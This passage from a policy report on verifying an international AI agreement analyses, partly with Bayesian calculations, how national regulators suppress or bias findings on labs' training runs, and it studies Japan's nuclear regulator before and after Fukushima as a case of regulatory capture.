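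Secrecy rules can make honest disclosure a crime, and they also disable many of the usual defences against regulatory capture. Moss and Carpenter credit courts, journalists and public comment procedures with keeping American regulators fairly honest, but judges can hardly review a decision that nobody knows about, and newspapers cannot campaign over it.

Finally, whoever approves the report's text can soften its findings. "The lab carried out one undeclared training run" can become "the authority identified scope for improvement in record-keeping", which is true but leaves out the training run. The verifier can check for such changes by comparing the report with any findings the authority publishes itself at home, but only if the minister doesn't control both.

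### What a clean report is worth

A calculation shows how much these pressures harm the verifier. Suppose that 10% of large training runs violate the agreement, and that the authority detects 90% of the violations and never accuses a lab falsely. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 are violations, and the authority detects 90 of them.

If the authority is honest, it reports all 90. The verifier gets clean reports on the other 910 runs, 10 of which are violations that the authority missed. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to about 1.1%.

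If the authority suppresses half its findings, 55 of its 955 clean reports (5.8%) cover runs that were violations. If it suppresses nine findings in ten, the figure rises to 91 of 991 (9.2%). The verifier put the chance of a violation at 10% before seeing any report, so in the second case it learns almost nothing from a clean one.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule:

P(violation | clean report) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq), where q = d(1 − s)

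Here *p* is the chance of a violation before the report arrives, *d* is the share of violations the authority detects, *s* is the share of its findings it suppresses, and *q* is the chance that a violation is reported to the verifier. The numerator is the chance that a violation happens and goes unreported, and the denominator is the total chance of a clean report.

| Authority | Share of violations detected | Share of findings suppressed | Chance that a violation reaches the verifier | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
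|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and well staffed | 90% | None | 90% | 1.1% |
| Honest but short of staff | 45% | None | 45% | 5.8% |
| Well staffed, hides half | 90% | 50% | 45% | 5.8% |
| Well staffed, hides nine in ten | 90% | 90% | 9% | 9.2% |

An honest regulator with too few inspectors gives the verifier no more assurance than a well-staffed one that hides half of what it finds. A government can therefore get clean reports without anyone lying if it cuts the inspection budget.

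The main danger is that the verifier will not know how much the authority suppresses. If it assumes the authority is honest when the authority is hiding nine in ten findings, it will put the chance of a violation at 1.1%, when the true chance is more than eight times as high. It may then send its own inspectors to another country and end up worse off than if it had received no reports. This resembles Moss and Carpenter's strong capture, in which regulation does net harm.

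The formula also assumes that the authority treats every lab alike, which a sponsoring government has little reason to want. Suppose a country has five labs with equal numbers of runs and violations, and the authority hides everything it finds at the one its government partly owns, which is a fifth of its findings. A verifier that knew only that overall fraction would calculate a 3% chance of a violation after a clean report on any of the labs. The true figure would be 1.1% for four of them and still 10% for the fifth.

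If labs learned that the authority was hiding its findings, more of them might also violate the agreement. If the share of runs that violate it rose from 10% to 20% while the authority hid nine in ten findings, 18.5% of runs with clean reports would be violations.

A long series of clean reports can be evidence that an authority is suppressing violations. Suppose 10% of runs are violations, and the verifier thinks the authority is equally likely to be honest or to suppress nine findings in ten. An honest authority would report ten unrelated runs as clean 39% of the time, and the dishonest one 91% of the time. After ten clean reports, the verifier should put the chance of dishonesty at about 70%. This figure depends on the 10% violation rate. If the country's labs obey the rules, an honest authority will also issue only clean reports, and the verifier can distinguish it from a dishonest one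 only by checking some runs itself.

### When the government dislikes the lab

A government can also push its regulator to be too harsh. Stigler wrote that the state may single out an industry for its own purposes, although he considered burdensome regulation the exception. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) counts biased enforcement among the hidden drawbacks of writing new laws for new technologies. He would rather rely on general laws that apply to everyone, "politically favored or not". An AI agreement could hardly work without specific rules on training runs, so it would carry this risk.

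A sponsor might want to hurt a competitor of the lab it partly owns, or punish a company that turned down a defence contract. It might also want to impress the verifier with its toughness without harming its own interests.

An authority can distort the record without making false accusations, by inspecting some labs more than others. If two labs break the rules equally often, but the authority inspects every run at the lab the government dislikes and only one in four at the lab the government partly owns, it will find about four times as many violations at the disliked lab. Every report will still be accurate. A verifier that treated a high number of reported violations as a sign of honesty would rate this authority highly.

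The assumption of no false alarms fails if the authority makes false accusations. Suppose it wrongly reports 20% of the disliked lab's lawful runs. Out of 1,000 runs at that lab, it would report 90 real violations and 180 false ones, so only a third of its accusations would be true. Its clean reports on the lab would still be reliable, since a run reported as clean would have a 1.4% chance of being a violation.

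So the verifier should give most weight to reports that go against the government's interests. An authority is probably right when it admits a violation at a lab its government owns, or when it clears a lab its government would like to see in trouble.

### Could a stake make oversight better?

There is a serious argument that sponsorship improves oversight. A government with seats on a lab's board can see plans and budgets that the lab would not volunteer to a regulator, and a government whose engineers use the lab's models every day will understand what the lab tells it. This would narrow the gap between what the industry knows and what the government knows, which is the problem Laffont and Tirole identified.

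Ignorance is a common reason for weak enforcement. One of Wei's interviewees said that enforcers failed for years to stop Facebook from enabling racially targeted housing advertisements because they did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply the old rules to it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that regulators of complex industries may seem to favor companies even while pursuing the public interest, because they need information that only the companies have.

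A sponsor also has more leverage than an ordinary regulator, because a large customer can threaten to cancel a contract immediately, while a lab can fight a fine in court for years. And a government that has invested in a lab and relies on it for security has good reason to prevent a disaster there.

Better access helps the verifier only if the authority passes on enough of what it learns. Suppose an authority with no stake in a lab detects 60% of violations and reports them all. After a clean report, the chance that the lab has committed a violation is 4.3%. If sponsorship raises detection to 95% but the authority hides half the violations it finds, that chance rises to 5.5%, so the verifier is worse off. In this example, sponsorship helps the verifier only if the authority hides less than about 37% of the violations it finds.

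A government can also get much of the same access to labs without holding a stake in them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that only a few companies build frontier systems, so their work is relatively easy to monitor by law without a huge expansion of the state. A law could require labs to share their training plans and let government engineers test their models. Board seats might give the government more information, but directors usually owe the company confidentiality, so what they learn may never reach the regulator.

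A government has real leverage over a lab it depends on, but that leverage is unreliable because the lab knows the government would hurt itself by carrying out its threats.

The wish to avoid a disaster is the best part of the argument, but that wish tends to be strongest after a disaster. Gordon and Hafer found that mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicised accidents. Japan's government had strong reasons to prevent a nuclear meltdown, but its regulator, NISA, failed to prevent one.

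Fear of accidents gives a sponsor no reason to tell other states about a hidden training run that went well. Those states would still want to know, because a more capable model could shift the balance of power between states.

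## How did Japan's nuclear regulator fail before Fukushima?

On 11 March 2011 a huge earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators, so the operators could no longer cool the reactors, and three cores melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its safety was regulated by the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

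Outsiders know far more about NISA than about most failed regulators. A parliamentary inquiry forced it to hand over internal documents, prosecutors questioned TEPCO's engineers, and foreign experts had examined NISA less than four years before the accident.

### A regulator inside the promoting ministry

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Japan's government and businesses worked together to expand nuclear power and reduce the country's dependence on imported fuel. NISA, the nuclear regulator, was not created until 2001. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), a report by foreign experts, describes NISA as a special agency attached to ANRE, the METI energy agency that helped set energy policy and promote nuclear power. NISA reviewed applications and inspected plants, but the METI minister signed the licences. The law required the minister to put safety first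 if it conflicted with promotion, so the public relied on him to rule against his own ministry's policy.

A separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to catch NISA's mistakes. It sat in the Cabinet Office, wrote the guides NISA used to judge reactors, and repeated NISA's review of each licence application. The minister had to consider the commission's opinion but could overrule it. Foreign experts learned that he had never needed to, because the reviewing bodies had always reached a consensus. The commission had about 110 staff, against roughly 350 working on nuclear safety at NISA and 460 at a support organisation that carried out inspections for NISA. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) traces the commission to the Science and Technology Agency, which the government had set up in the 1950s partly to help build the nuclear industry.

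NISA had two kinds of staff. Its "policy makers" joined METI from university and usually changed jobs every two or three years, often moving to other parts of the ministry. Its "experts" joined mid-career, mostly from private companies, including reactor makers and operators, and tended to stay. A manager could oversee TEPCO for three years and then move to another job in a ministry that wanted more reactors. The colleagues who understood the reactors best had often learned about them in the industry.

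Some officials also took jobs in the industry after retiring, a common practice in Japan known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Toru Ishida, who ran ANRE until 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011 and resigned that April, after the accident. METI counted 68 former officials who had taken posts at power companies over the previous fifty years. That is not many for half a century, but the count excludes officials who hoped for such a job but never got one.

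### What the parliamentary inquiry found

The fullest account of NISA's conduct is *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012). Japan's parliament, the Diet, created the ten-member commission by law and gave it the power to demand documents. In six months, it interviewed 1,167 people for a total of more than 900 hours and broadcast nearly all its meetings. The commission concluded that the accident was "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

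Some people involved in the inquiry had expected its conclusion. One participant wrote in the newsletter of CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, that the conclusion had always been obvious to critics of the industry, and that the inquiry's powers had let it add the evidence. So the inquiry's individual findings deserve more weight than its general conclusion.

NAIIC's most damaging finding concerns station blackouts, in which a plant loses its electricity supply, as Fukushima Daiichi did. It found that NISA told operators they need not plan for one, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place, and only then asked them to write a report justifying that decision. NISA ignored several requests for evidence of this, and the commission had to use its legal powers to get it. The regulators also generally asked operators about their intentions before introducing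 a new rule. Regulators normally consult companies, which know what a rule will cost, but here the consultation could determine whether a rule was introduced at all.

In 1991, an advisory panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission left operators to work out the details of preparing for severe accidents, meaning accidents worse than a plant was designed to withstand. Their plans covered operator error and other internal faults but left out earthquakes and tsunamis, and some of the emergency equipment was weaker than the equipment for normal operation. When the regulators began moving towards binding rules in 2010, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' lobby, pressed them to slow down. The utilities wanted to avoid lawsuits and expensive changes to reactors already in use.

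TEPCO's manual had no instructions for a long blackout. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American regulators had ordered their plants to prepare for large losses of equipment. NAIIC thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had passed those measures on and TEPCO had adopted them.

NISA tolerated a delay it knew about in the **seismic re-check** of existing plants. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guidelines, and NISA told operators to check their plants against them. Engineers had designed Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor for ground acceleration of 265 gal, while TEPCO's new assessment assumed 600. TEPCO's interim report on Unit 5 covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other important safety installations, and NISA accepted it. The full check was due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to finish it in January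 2016. By March 2011 TEPCO had reinforced nothing at Units 1 to 3, the three that melted down.

NISA's power was partly limited because, as Kurokawa and Ninomiya point out, Japanese law had no "back-fitting" system that would make old plants meet new standards. But NISA could have pressed for such a law, or at least disclosed that TEPCO was running six years late, and it did neither. Whether the missing reinforcements contributed to the meltdowns is still disputed. NAIIC suspected that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, whereas TEPCO blamed the tsunami.

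Warnings about tsunamis came years before the accident. In July 2002, the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a magnitude-8 tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. According to NAIIC, the parliamentary inquiry into the accident, both the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, knew from 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could knock out all its power. NISA ordered no protection. It told the public nothing about its evaluations of the plant's tsunami defences and kept no records of them, so outsiders could not have challenged it. NISA also accepted a method for estimating wave heights from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers without checking it, although the power companies had been improperly involved in producing it.

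*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) draws on evidence that prosecutors gathered in 2012 and 2013 but that became public only in court, from 2017. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used the government's 2002 evaluation to calculate that a tsunami could reach up to 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's civil engineers began planning a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineering society for more research and to keep the plant's tsunami assumptions unchanged until that research was finished. Makoto Takao, who had worked on the plans, testified that he "lost heart". His group manager saw the decision as buying time. In 2009 the engineers proposed a team to work on countermeasures, which the company also rejected.

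NISA received the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. That partly excuses the regulator, which could hardly have acted on the estimate before seeing it. But it had known about the 2002 evaluation for almost nine years, and it could have told TEPCO to do the same calculation and hand over the result.

The utilities' federation also tried to persuade experts to relax radiation protection standards, according to the inquiry's full report. For years, the power companies had paid travel costs for Japanese members of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries use to set radiation limits. Scientists who took the money denied that it had influenced them, and nothing shows that the international recommendations would have been stricter without it. The episode is evidence of how the industry operated, but it had nothing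 to do with the meltdowns.

### The informant and the falsified records

NISA had already received a warning about TEPCO's honesty. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected TEPCO reactors for General Electric, told the ministry in a letter that the company had concealed damage at Fukushima Daiichi. Officials passed his identity to TEPCO and left the company to investigate itself. The public learned only in August 2002 that TEPCO had falsified inspection records at several reactors since the 1980s. The company's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut down for checks.

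The regulator could be hard on TEPCO once a scandal was public, but during the two years before that, it had exposed the informant and protected the company. Sugaoka later said he could no longer find work in the industry. Any TEPCO employee considering a similar letter could see that they might also be exposed and lose their livelihood.

The IAEA's team of foreign experts, which visited in 2007, called Japan's formal whistleblowing system commendable. Japan had set it up after an accident at a fuel plant in 1999, and the team counted 36 reports from companies' staff, several of which had revealed wrongdoing, including TEPCO's falsification. But judging a whistleblowing system by the number of reports leaves out what happens to the people who make them.

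The team knew that companies had covered up incidents, and it praised METI for ordering an investigation across the energy industry, which revealed many more past events. NISA assured the team that it had seen no sign of cover-ups since improving its inspections.

### What the 2007 peer review said

A peer review mission is a visit by foreign experts who compare a national regulator with international standards. The mission to Japan lasted from 25 to 30 June 2007. Its ten outside experts came from nine countries, including the United States, China and South Korea. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, led it. Japan asked for the mission and chose its scope, covering nuclear power plant safety but not radiation protection. The experts worked from NISA's self-assessment and documents, interviews, visits and one inspection they observed. The IAEA describes such a mission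 as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other.

The standard it applied is clear. A regulator must be "effectively independent" of any body that promotes nuclear technology or runs the plants, so that it can make decisions without pressure from interests that conflict with safety. The team concluded that NISA met it:

> NISA is effectively independent from ANRE, in correspondence with the GS-R-1.

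GS-R-1 is the standard's code. The team also suggested that the law could reflect this independence more clearly in future. A suggestion is the weaker of the team's two kinds of advice.

The finding mentions only ANRE, although the same page of the report says that METI also promoted nuclear energy. NISA was part of METI, shared its staff and exercised powers delegated by METI's minister. The team gave no example of NISA refusing something that ANRE or METI wanted, which would have been the best evidence of independence in practice. The team seems to have relied on NISA's formal duties and the minister's legal obligation to put safety first.

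The IAEA mission found NISA's place in METI acceptable. It did urge Japan to clarify its regulator's role, but that recommendation concerned how NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission divided their work, especially in writing safety guides. Press accounts mentioned the recommendation after the accident, and readers could easily have mistaken it for a warning about NISA's place in METI.

The experts did notice several weaknesses that mattered later. They wrote that Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than its plants were designed to handle, because it considered the plants safe enough already, and that operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. They saw that foreign accidents seldom led to changes in Japan. They recommended that inspectors be free to enter plants and question people at any time, since the law allowed full inspections only in certain periods. They also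 worried about staff rotation. But on severe accidents, they only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach, which it could do by carrying on as before.

They also had the impression that NISA overruled operators and made many detailed decisions itself instead of listening to them, and they advised it to build mutual trust with the industry. Five years later NAIIC described NISA's relations with the industry as far too cosy. Both could be right if NISA was strict about paperwork and hardware tests but lenient about anything that might close a reactor. A visitor who saw the daily inspections would then misjudge how it handled big decisions.

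The difference in access also mattered. The experts praised NISA's "open, transparent and learning attitude" during a visit it had spent months preparing for, whereas NAIIC got the blackout documents by compulsion. The experts were also colleagues of the people they reviewed. By June 2011, Lacoste chaired the IAEA commission that approves safety standards, and a deputy head of NISA was a member, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the 2012 final report of the Japanese cabinet's inquiry. Nothing suggests that this relationship softened the 2007 findings, but regulators who will soon visit each other's countries have some reason to temper their criticism.

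The team had visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which TEPCO also operated. Sixteen days after the mission ended, an earthquake shook that plant harder than its designers had allowed for and shut it down. The IAEA published the review that December.

The IAEA normally sends a follow-up mission after a few years to check what a country has done about its advice. Japan had no follow-up on the 2007 advice before March 2011. The IAEA carries out these reviews only at a government's request, so Japan could go without one without breaking any obligation or explaining itself. Japan also took part in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which governments review each other's national reports, but the convention gave the IAEA no right to send a team.

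The next full review came in January 2016, after a new regulator, the NRA, had replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. Kurokawa and Ninomiya report that the review's leader, Philippe Jamet, said inspectors should be able to go where they wanted at any time. The 2007 team had recommended the same thing, and Jamet had given the closing remarks at that mission. Those nuclear experts had identified the problem in less than a week, but it remained almost nine years later, even after the triple meltdown.

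### Was it capture?

NAIIC called the relationship between NISA and the utilities a typical example of regulatory capture. There are at least three other explanations for the regulator's failure, some of them from NAIIC's report.

One explanation is culture. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, NAIIC's chairman, wrote in his introduction that the disaster was "Made in Japan", and blamed obedience, reluctance to question authority and insularity. Kitamura, who worked at the industry's safety institute, agreed in *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?* that the causes lay deep in Japanese society. The private Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), which published Okuyama's chapter, described Japanese officials and companies as captives of their own "villages".

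National culture probably doesn't fully explain the failure, though it may explain why so few people at NISA objected. TEPCO's civil engineers objected twice, and their managers overruled them. Another utility's plant, Onagawa, was closer to the earthquake's centre and had the same national culture and regulator, but it stood almost 15 metres above the sea and its reactors shut down safely. Regulators have also failed in similar ways in countries with very different habits, as the United States did with offshore drilling. Culture is also the least useful diagnosis for anyone designing an institution, because a law cannot change it quickly.

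A second explanation is **lack of competence**. NAIIC thought the regulators lacked the necessary expertise, and rotating managers every few years probably made this worse. The 2007 mission, however, had praised NISA's recruitment and training for producing high technical competence. The two judgments are hard to reconcile, though the mission's worries about rotation are closer to NAIIC's view.

NISA's important errors nearly all saved the utilities money or kept reactors running. Incompetence alone would be expected to produce mistakes in both directions, since a regulator that did not understand blackouts might have demanded too much protection as easily as too little. NAIIC treated ignorance as a route to capture, because regulators who did not know enough let the operators decide. That fits the research on American regulators that come to depend on companies for information.

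The best alternative explanation to regulatory capture is that NISA and TEPCO sincerely misjudged the risk. The cabinet inquiry's chapter, *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, reports interviews with seismologists about their views before 2011. They generally had not expected a magnitude-9 earthquake off that coast. Many believed that such earthquakes happened only where young tectonic plates converge, as off Chile, and that events absent from the historical record would not happen in future. They were split on the 2002 evaluation. Kunihiko Shimazaki defended it, arguing that a few centuries of records could not rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, while others thought such earthquakes would occur only in particular places. A government disaster council left this type of earthquake out of its planning in 2006.

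Japan's Supreme Court gave this explanation some support in June 2022, when it held that the state was not liable to evacuees because a seawall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out. The real tsunami also came over the eastern side of the site, where the calculation had predicted no flooding. But the ruling was about whether a government order would have prevented the accident, so it does not show that NISA had good reasons for not issuing one.

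Even on TEPCO's own figures, the risk deserved more attention. The company estimated the chance of a tsunami larger than the plant was designed for at around 1 in 10,000 a year and concluded that the danger was not high. Over 40 years that comes to about 0.4%, which a single company might accept. But if each of Japan's 17 nuclear plants faced the same independent risk, the chance that at least one would be hit within 40 years is 1 − 0.9999^680, or about 6.6%. A regulator responsible for all 17 should have been much more worried than TEPCO, but NISA adopted the company's view.

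Inside TEPCO, the people who knew the subject best believed the warning. One of them, the engineer Toshimichi Kaneto, testified that he had no technical grounds to overturn the 2002 evaluation and expected the new research to confirm it. The doubts came from managers who would have to pay for the wall. According to Okuyama, one manager told prosecutors that he had felt uncomfortable with the 15.7-metre figure and thought it unrealistic to build for such a wave. When the science is uncertain, it is easy to believe whatever requires the least spending, so it can be hard to tell a sincere mistake from one driven by self-interest.

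The blackout episode is much stronger evidence of capture. A plant can lose power for many reasons, so seismologists' disagreements were irrelevant, and NISA's request for a ready-made justification does not look like an honest error. The federation's campaign against binding severe-accident rules is also good evidence, because Japan still had no such rules when the accident happened. The seismic re-check is weaker evidence. NAIIC showed that NISA consented to the delay and that TEPCO benefited, but the delay was partly due to NISA's lack of legal power.

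Other findings point to the government's own interests. In one case, officials protected a national programme without needing a company to ask them to. From 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission was revising its emergency guidelines to match new international standards. It feared that the changes would alarm residents who had heard for years that nuclear power was safe, and might turn them against a project then under way to burn plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. According to NAIIC, the commission failed to introduce the standards in any substantial way.

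It is unclear whether TEPCO or the government was in charge. NAIIC portrayed TEPCO both as manipulating the regulators and as obeying METI, which drove nuclear policy. An earlier private inquiry, which Okuyama cites, called this arrangement "privately administered national policy". The state wanted nuclear power and left private companies to produce it, and the companies could answer any criticism by saying they had met the government's standards.

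Capture therefore explains only part of the failure. Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring that industry influence cause the harm, which fits the blackout and severe-accident rules well but the tsunami decisions only in part. The government's dual role explains failures that lobbying does not, such as the timid emergency guidelines. It also meant that the lobbyists were dealing with a regulator whose ministry already shared their goals.

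### Would an AI authority fail in the same way?

Of NISA's failings, its habit of letting companies write the technical case is probably the most likely to recur. A national AI authority would be tempted to ask a lab why one of its training runs falls outside the agreement and then adopt the lab's answer. It could guard against this by requiring its own staff to write the first analysis and by keeping a record that the verifier can read later.

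An authority would also find it hard to contradict its own assurances. NISA had told the public that nuclear plants were safe, so each new rule implied it had been wrong. A government would be in the same position if it had repeatedly told a rival state that its own labs obey an agreement, and its authority then found a violation.

Japan's report to the IAEA on the Fukushima accident was close to a report to an international verifier. Like TEPCO, it said that operators had manually stopped an emergency cooling system at Unit 1 because the reactor was cooling faster than the manual allowed. Several of the workers involved told NAIIC that they had stopped it to check for a leak, because pressure was falling rapidly. The difference mattered because a leak would suggest earthquake damage, which TEPCO denied. The government may have repeated the company's account in good faith, but the IAEA would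 have heard the workers' version only by asking them.

Officials can also suppress information without an order from above. On 14 March 2011 TEPCO kept quiet about rising pressure in the Unit 3 reactor because NISA had banned the announcement. The prime minister's office had asked only to be told what TEPCO's announcements would contain.

Other features of the Japanese case would apply less well to frontier AI. Japan's utilities were regional monopolies, represented by one federation, and had little reason to report each other. Frontier AI labs compete for customers and staff, so a lab that learns of a rival's hidden training run might well tell the authority, or the verifier directly. Such reports would be less likely if the government owned shares in all the labs.

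An AI authority would also have less time to change course than NISA did. NISA waited four and a half years for a seismic check that TEPCO never finished, and it could still have changed course for most of that time, whereas an AI training run lasts only a few months.

Nuclear regulators could be judged against international standards, although *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* notes that countries were free not to adopt them. AI has no standards as settled as these, which would make it harder for visiting experts to say that an authority is too lenient.

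NISA also mostly had to judge how dangerous a known plant was, whereas an AI authority would often have to establish whether a lab had broken a rule at all. The falsified inspection records are the closer parallel to that task, and they were discovered because one man wrote a letter. The tsunami exposed NISA's other failures, but a hidden training run that causes no accident might never be discovered.

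## Does separating the regulator from the promoter work?

Japan responded to the Fukushima accident by taking nuclear regulation away from its industry ministry, METI. The United States split its nuclear agency in 1974, told its air safety regulator to stop promoting aviation in 1996, and broke up its offshore drilling agency after an oil spill in 2010. Most of these reforms helped, because a ministry that no longer employs the regulators cannot give them orders. But the regulators still learned much of what they knew from the companies, and still needed the government to back them when they said no.

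### Japan's new nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012 under five commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints with the Diet's consent. It formally belongs to the Environment Ministry, which does not promote nuclear power. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) describes its other protections. The NRA sends its budget request to the Finance Ministry, and the promoting ministries have no part in approving it. After a five-year transition, a "no-return rule" stopped NRA staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear energy. This removed a strong reason that NISA's managers had to keep METI happy.

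The Diet also gave the NRA the back-fitting power that NISA had lacked. Old reactors had to meet the newest standards before restarting, and since the whole fleet had shut down after the accident, the NRA could keep a reactor closed by withholding approval. In late 2019, 8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity was running, compared with 48 before the accident, according to *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020). Some of that drop had little to do with the NRA, because courts and local governors also blocked restarts and companies gave up on their oldest plants. The article calls the NRA's approach robust but attributes much of it to the chairman's personality, so the NRA might become less strict under a different chairman.

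Individual decisions are better evidence of independence. In 2015 the NRA told the science ministry to find another operator for Monju, an experimental reactor with a long record of safety violations, and the government decided to close it the following year. The NRA also effectively banned TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of failures in the plant's defences against terrorism, according to Jiji Press' *Classified Documents Mishandled at TEPCO N-Plant*. In November 2024 it issued its first outright rejection under the new standards, refusing to let Unit 2 of the Tsuruga plant restart because the operator could not rule out an active fault underneath.

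The Tsuruga case also showed how much the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) relies on what companies give it. The operator, Japan Atomic Power, had rewritten borehole data in the documents it submitted, and the NRA judged that this had significantly affected its work. In January 2026 the NRA suspended its review of another plant, Hamaoka, because Chubu Electric had cherry-picked data on earthquake risk, which the NRA's chairman called a fabrication, according to Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026). The NRA was firm in both cases once it knew, but its independence from METI had not given it any earthquake data of its own.

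Some officials also stayed close to the companies. In January 2013, four months after the NRA was set up, a senior official gave Japan Atomic Power a draft report on the faults beneath Tsuruga about a week before publication. The Japan Times' *Senior NRA official axed over data leak* (2013) reported that the NRA removed him.

### How energy policy came back

The government kept the power to choose the commissioners. One of the first was Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who had defended the 2002 tsunami warning. He left when his term ended in 2014, after power companies and pro-nuclear politicians had complained that he was too strict. Of the two commissioners appointed that year, one was a nuclear engineer who had received donations from nuclear companies. The other was Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist who turned out to be at least as stubborn as Shimazaki, so the appointments are not clear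 evidence that the government was choosing a softer regulator.

The most serious test came in 2022, when Prime Minister Fumio Kishida wanted old reactors to run for longer. Japan had limited reactors to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20, under the stricter rules it adopted after Fukushima. According to *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency* (2023), an Asahi Shimbun editorial reprinted by RNA News, officials in the NRA's secretariat began meeting METI's energy agency behind closed doors in late July to discuss the change. They held seven meetings and dozens of phone calls, kept no records of the meetings, and did not tell the commissioners, who did not ask the secretariat to review the rules until early October.

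The secretariat denied that it had negotiated over safety rules. Yet it had asked the energy agency to drop certain safety provisions from the planned bill and had begun work on its own bill. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, saw nothing wrong with the talks because the commissioners made the final decision. But the staff influence that decision by choosing which options the commissioners see and how much time they have to consider them.

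Former METI officials had held the top three posts in the secretariat since that summer. The no-return rule did not prevent this, because it bars NRA staff from moving to METI but not the reverse. Being unable to return to the ministry should have made these officials more independent of it, but they brought its contacts and way of thinking with them.

The industry association JAIF explains that the new system moved the 60-year limit from the reactor safety law to the Electricity Business Act, which METI administers. METI can now exclude from the count any time a reactor was shut for reasons beyond the operator's control, and it describes this as a matter of "utilization policy". In JAIF's example, a reactor that had been idle for ten years could run until it was 70.

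The NRA arguably kept the decision that matters most for safety. It now examines each plant at 30 years and every ten years after that, and it can refuse to let one continue. All five commissioners supported the draft in December 2022, but Ishiwatari then opposed it, arguing that no new scientific finding justified the change. The NRA adopted it over his objection in February 2023. Claims Journal (2023) reported that Kishida's Cabinet had approved a plan only the Friday before to maximise the use of nuclear power. The separation still prevents METI officials from ordering the NRA to approve an unsafe reactor, but it did not stop the government from taking a fixed limit away from the regulator.

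After the meetings came to light, the NRA told its secretariat to record and publish future meetings with other departments about nuclear power. The rule does not cover telephone calls.

### What the foreign reviewers made of it

The IAEA's 2016 team had firmer grounds for calling the NRA independent than the 2007 team had for calling NISA independent. It cited the NRA's openness and some of its decisions, as well as its separation from METI. The team's main worry was competence, and it told Japan to attract more experienced staff and change the law to make inspections more effective.

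This time the IAEA followed up, and its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020) closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions from 2016. Inspectors had gained stronger powers, thirteen years after foreign experts first asked for them. Competence was still a problem, because senior researchers were reaching the compulsory retirement age of 60 and the NRA was replacing them mainly with younger people who knew less.

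The NRA also asked the 2020 team for advice on a dilemma. The Japanese public was very sensitive to any sign that regulators were close to the companies, but the companies had the training courses and many of the experts. The team favoured more formal and informal contact. It suggested that regulators could train with a company as long as they did not work on that company's files for the next two or three years.

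Kazuto Suzuki made a similar complaint in the concluding chapter of a private commission's ten-year report on Fukushima. In *Creating the “shape of this country”*, he wrote that the NRA's independence "tended to 'isolation'". In his account, the NRA sets companies "homework", the companies complete it, and everyone then assumes the plant is safe. Operators have no reason to do more than the homework requires, and the regulator must identify every danger alone. The NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, had insisted on public discussions with operators because he feared that private ones would arouse suspicion. Suzuki replied that a company the public distrusts can hardly argue in front of cameras that a rule is badly designed.

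He has a point about expertise, but the 2022 meetings make Tanaka's caution look sensible. Private contact with METI damaged the NRA's reputation. The anti-nuclear group CNIC now objects to private contact with the companies as well. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) found staff on loan from regulated companies and their subcontractors in the NRA's licensing departments and regional offices. They are few among the NRA's 1,064 employees, and the rules bar them from work that concerns their own employer. But they could still help a competitor's application, expecting the competitor's staff to help their employer's in return.

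The third review took place from 26 January to 6 February 2026. The IAEA sent its report on 6 May, and the NRA published it a week later, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). On 2 March, before the report was sent, Japan's ambassador told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the mission had confirmed a stronger regulatory framework and a highly independent regulator, according to Kaifu's *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2026). Governments naturally advertise a good review, so the governors of an AI verifier should expect the same and wait for the full text.

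### The American nuclear split of 1974

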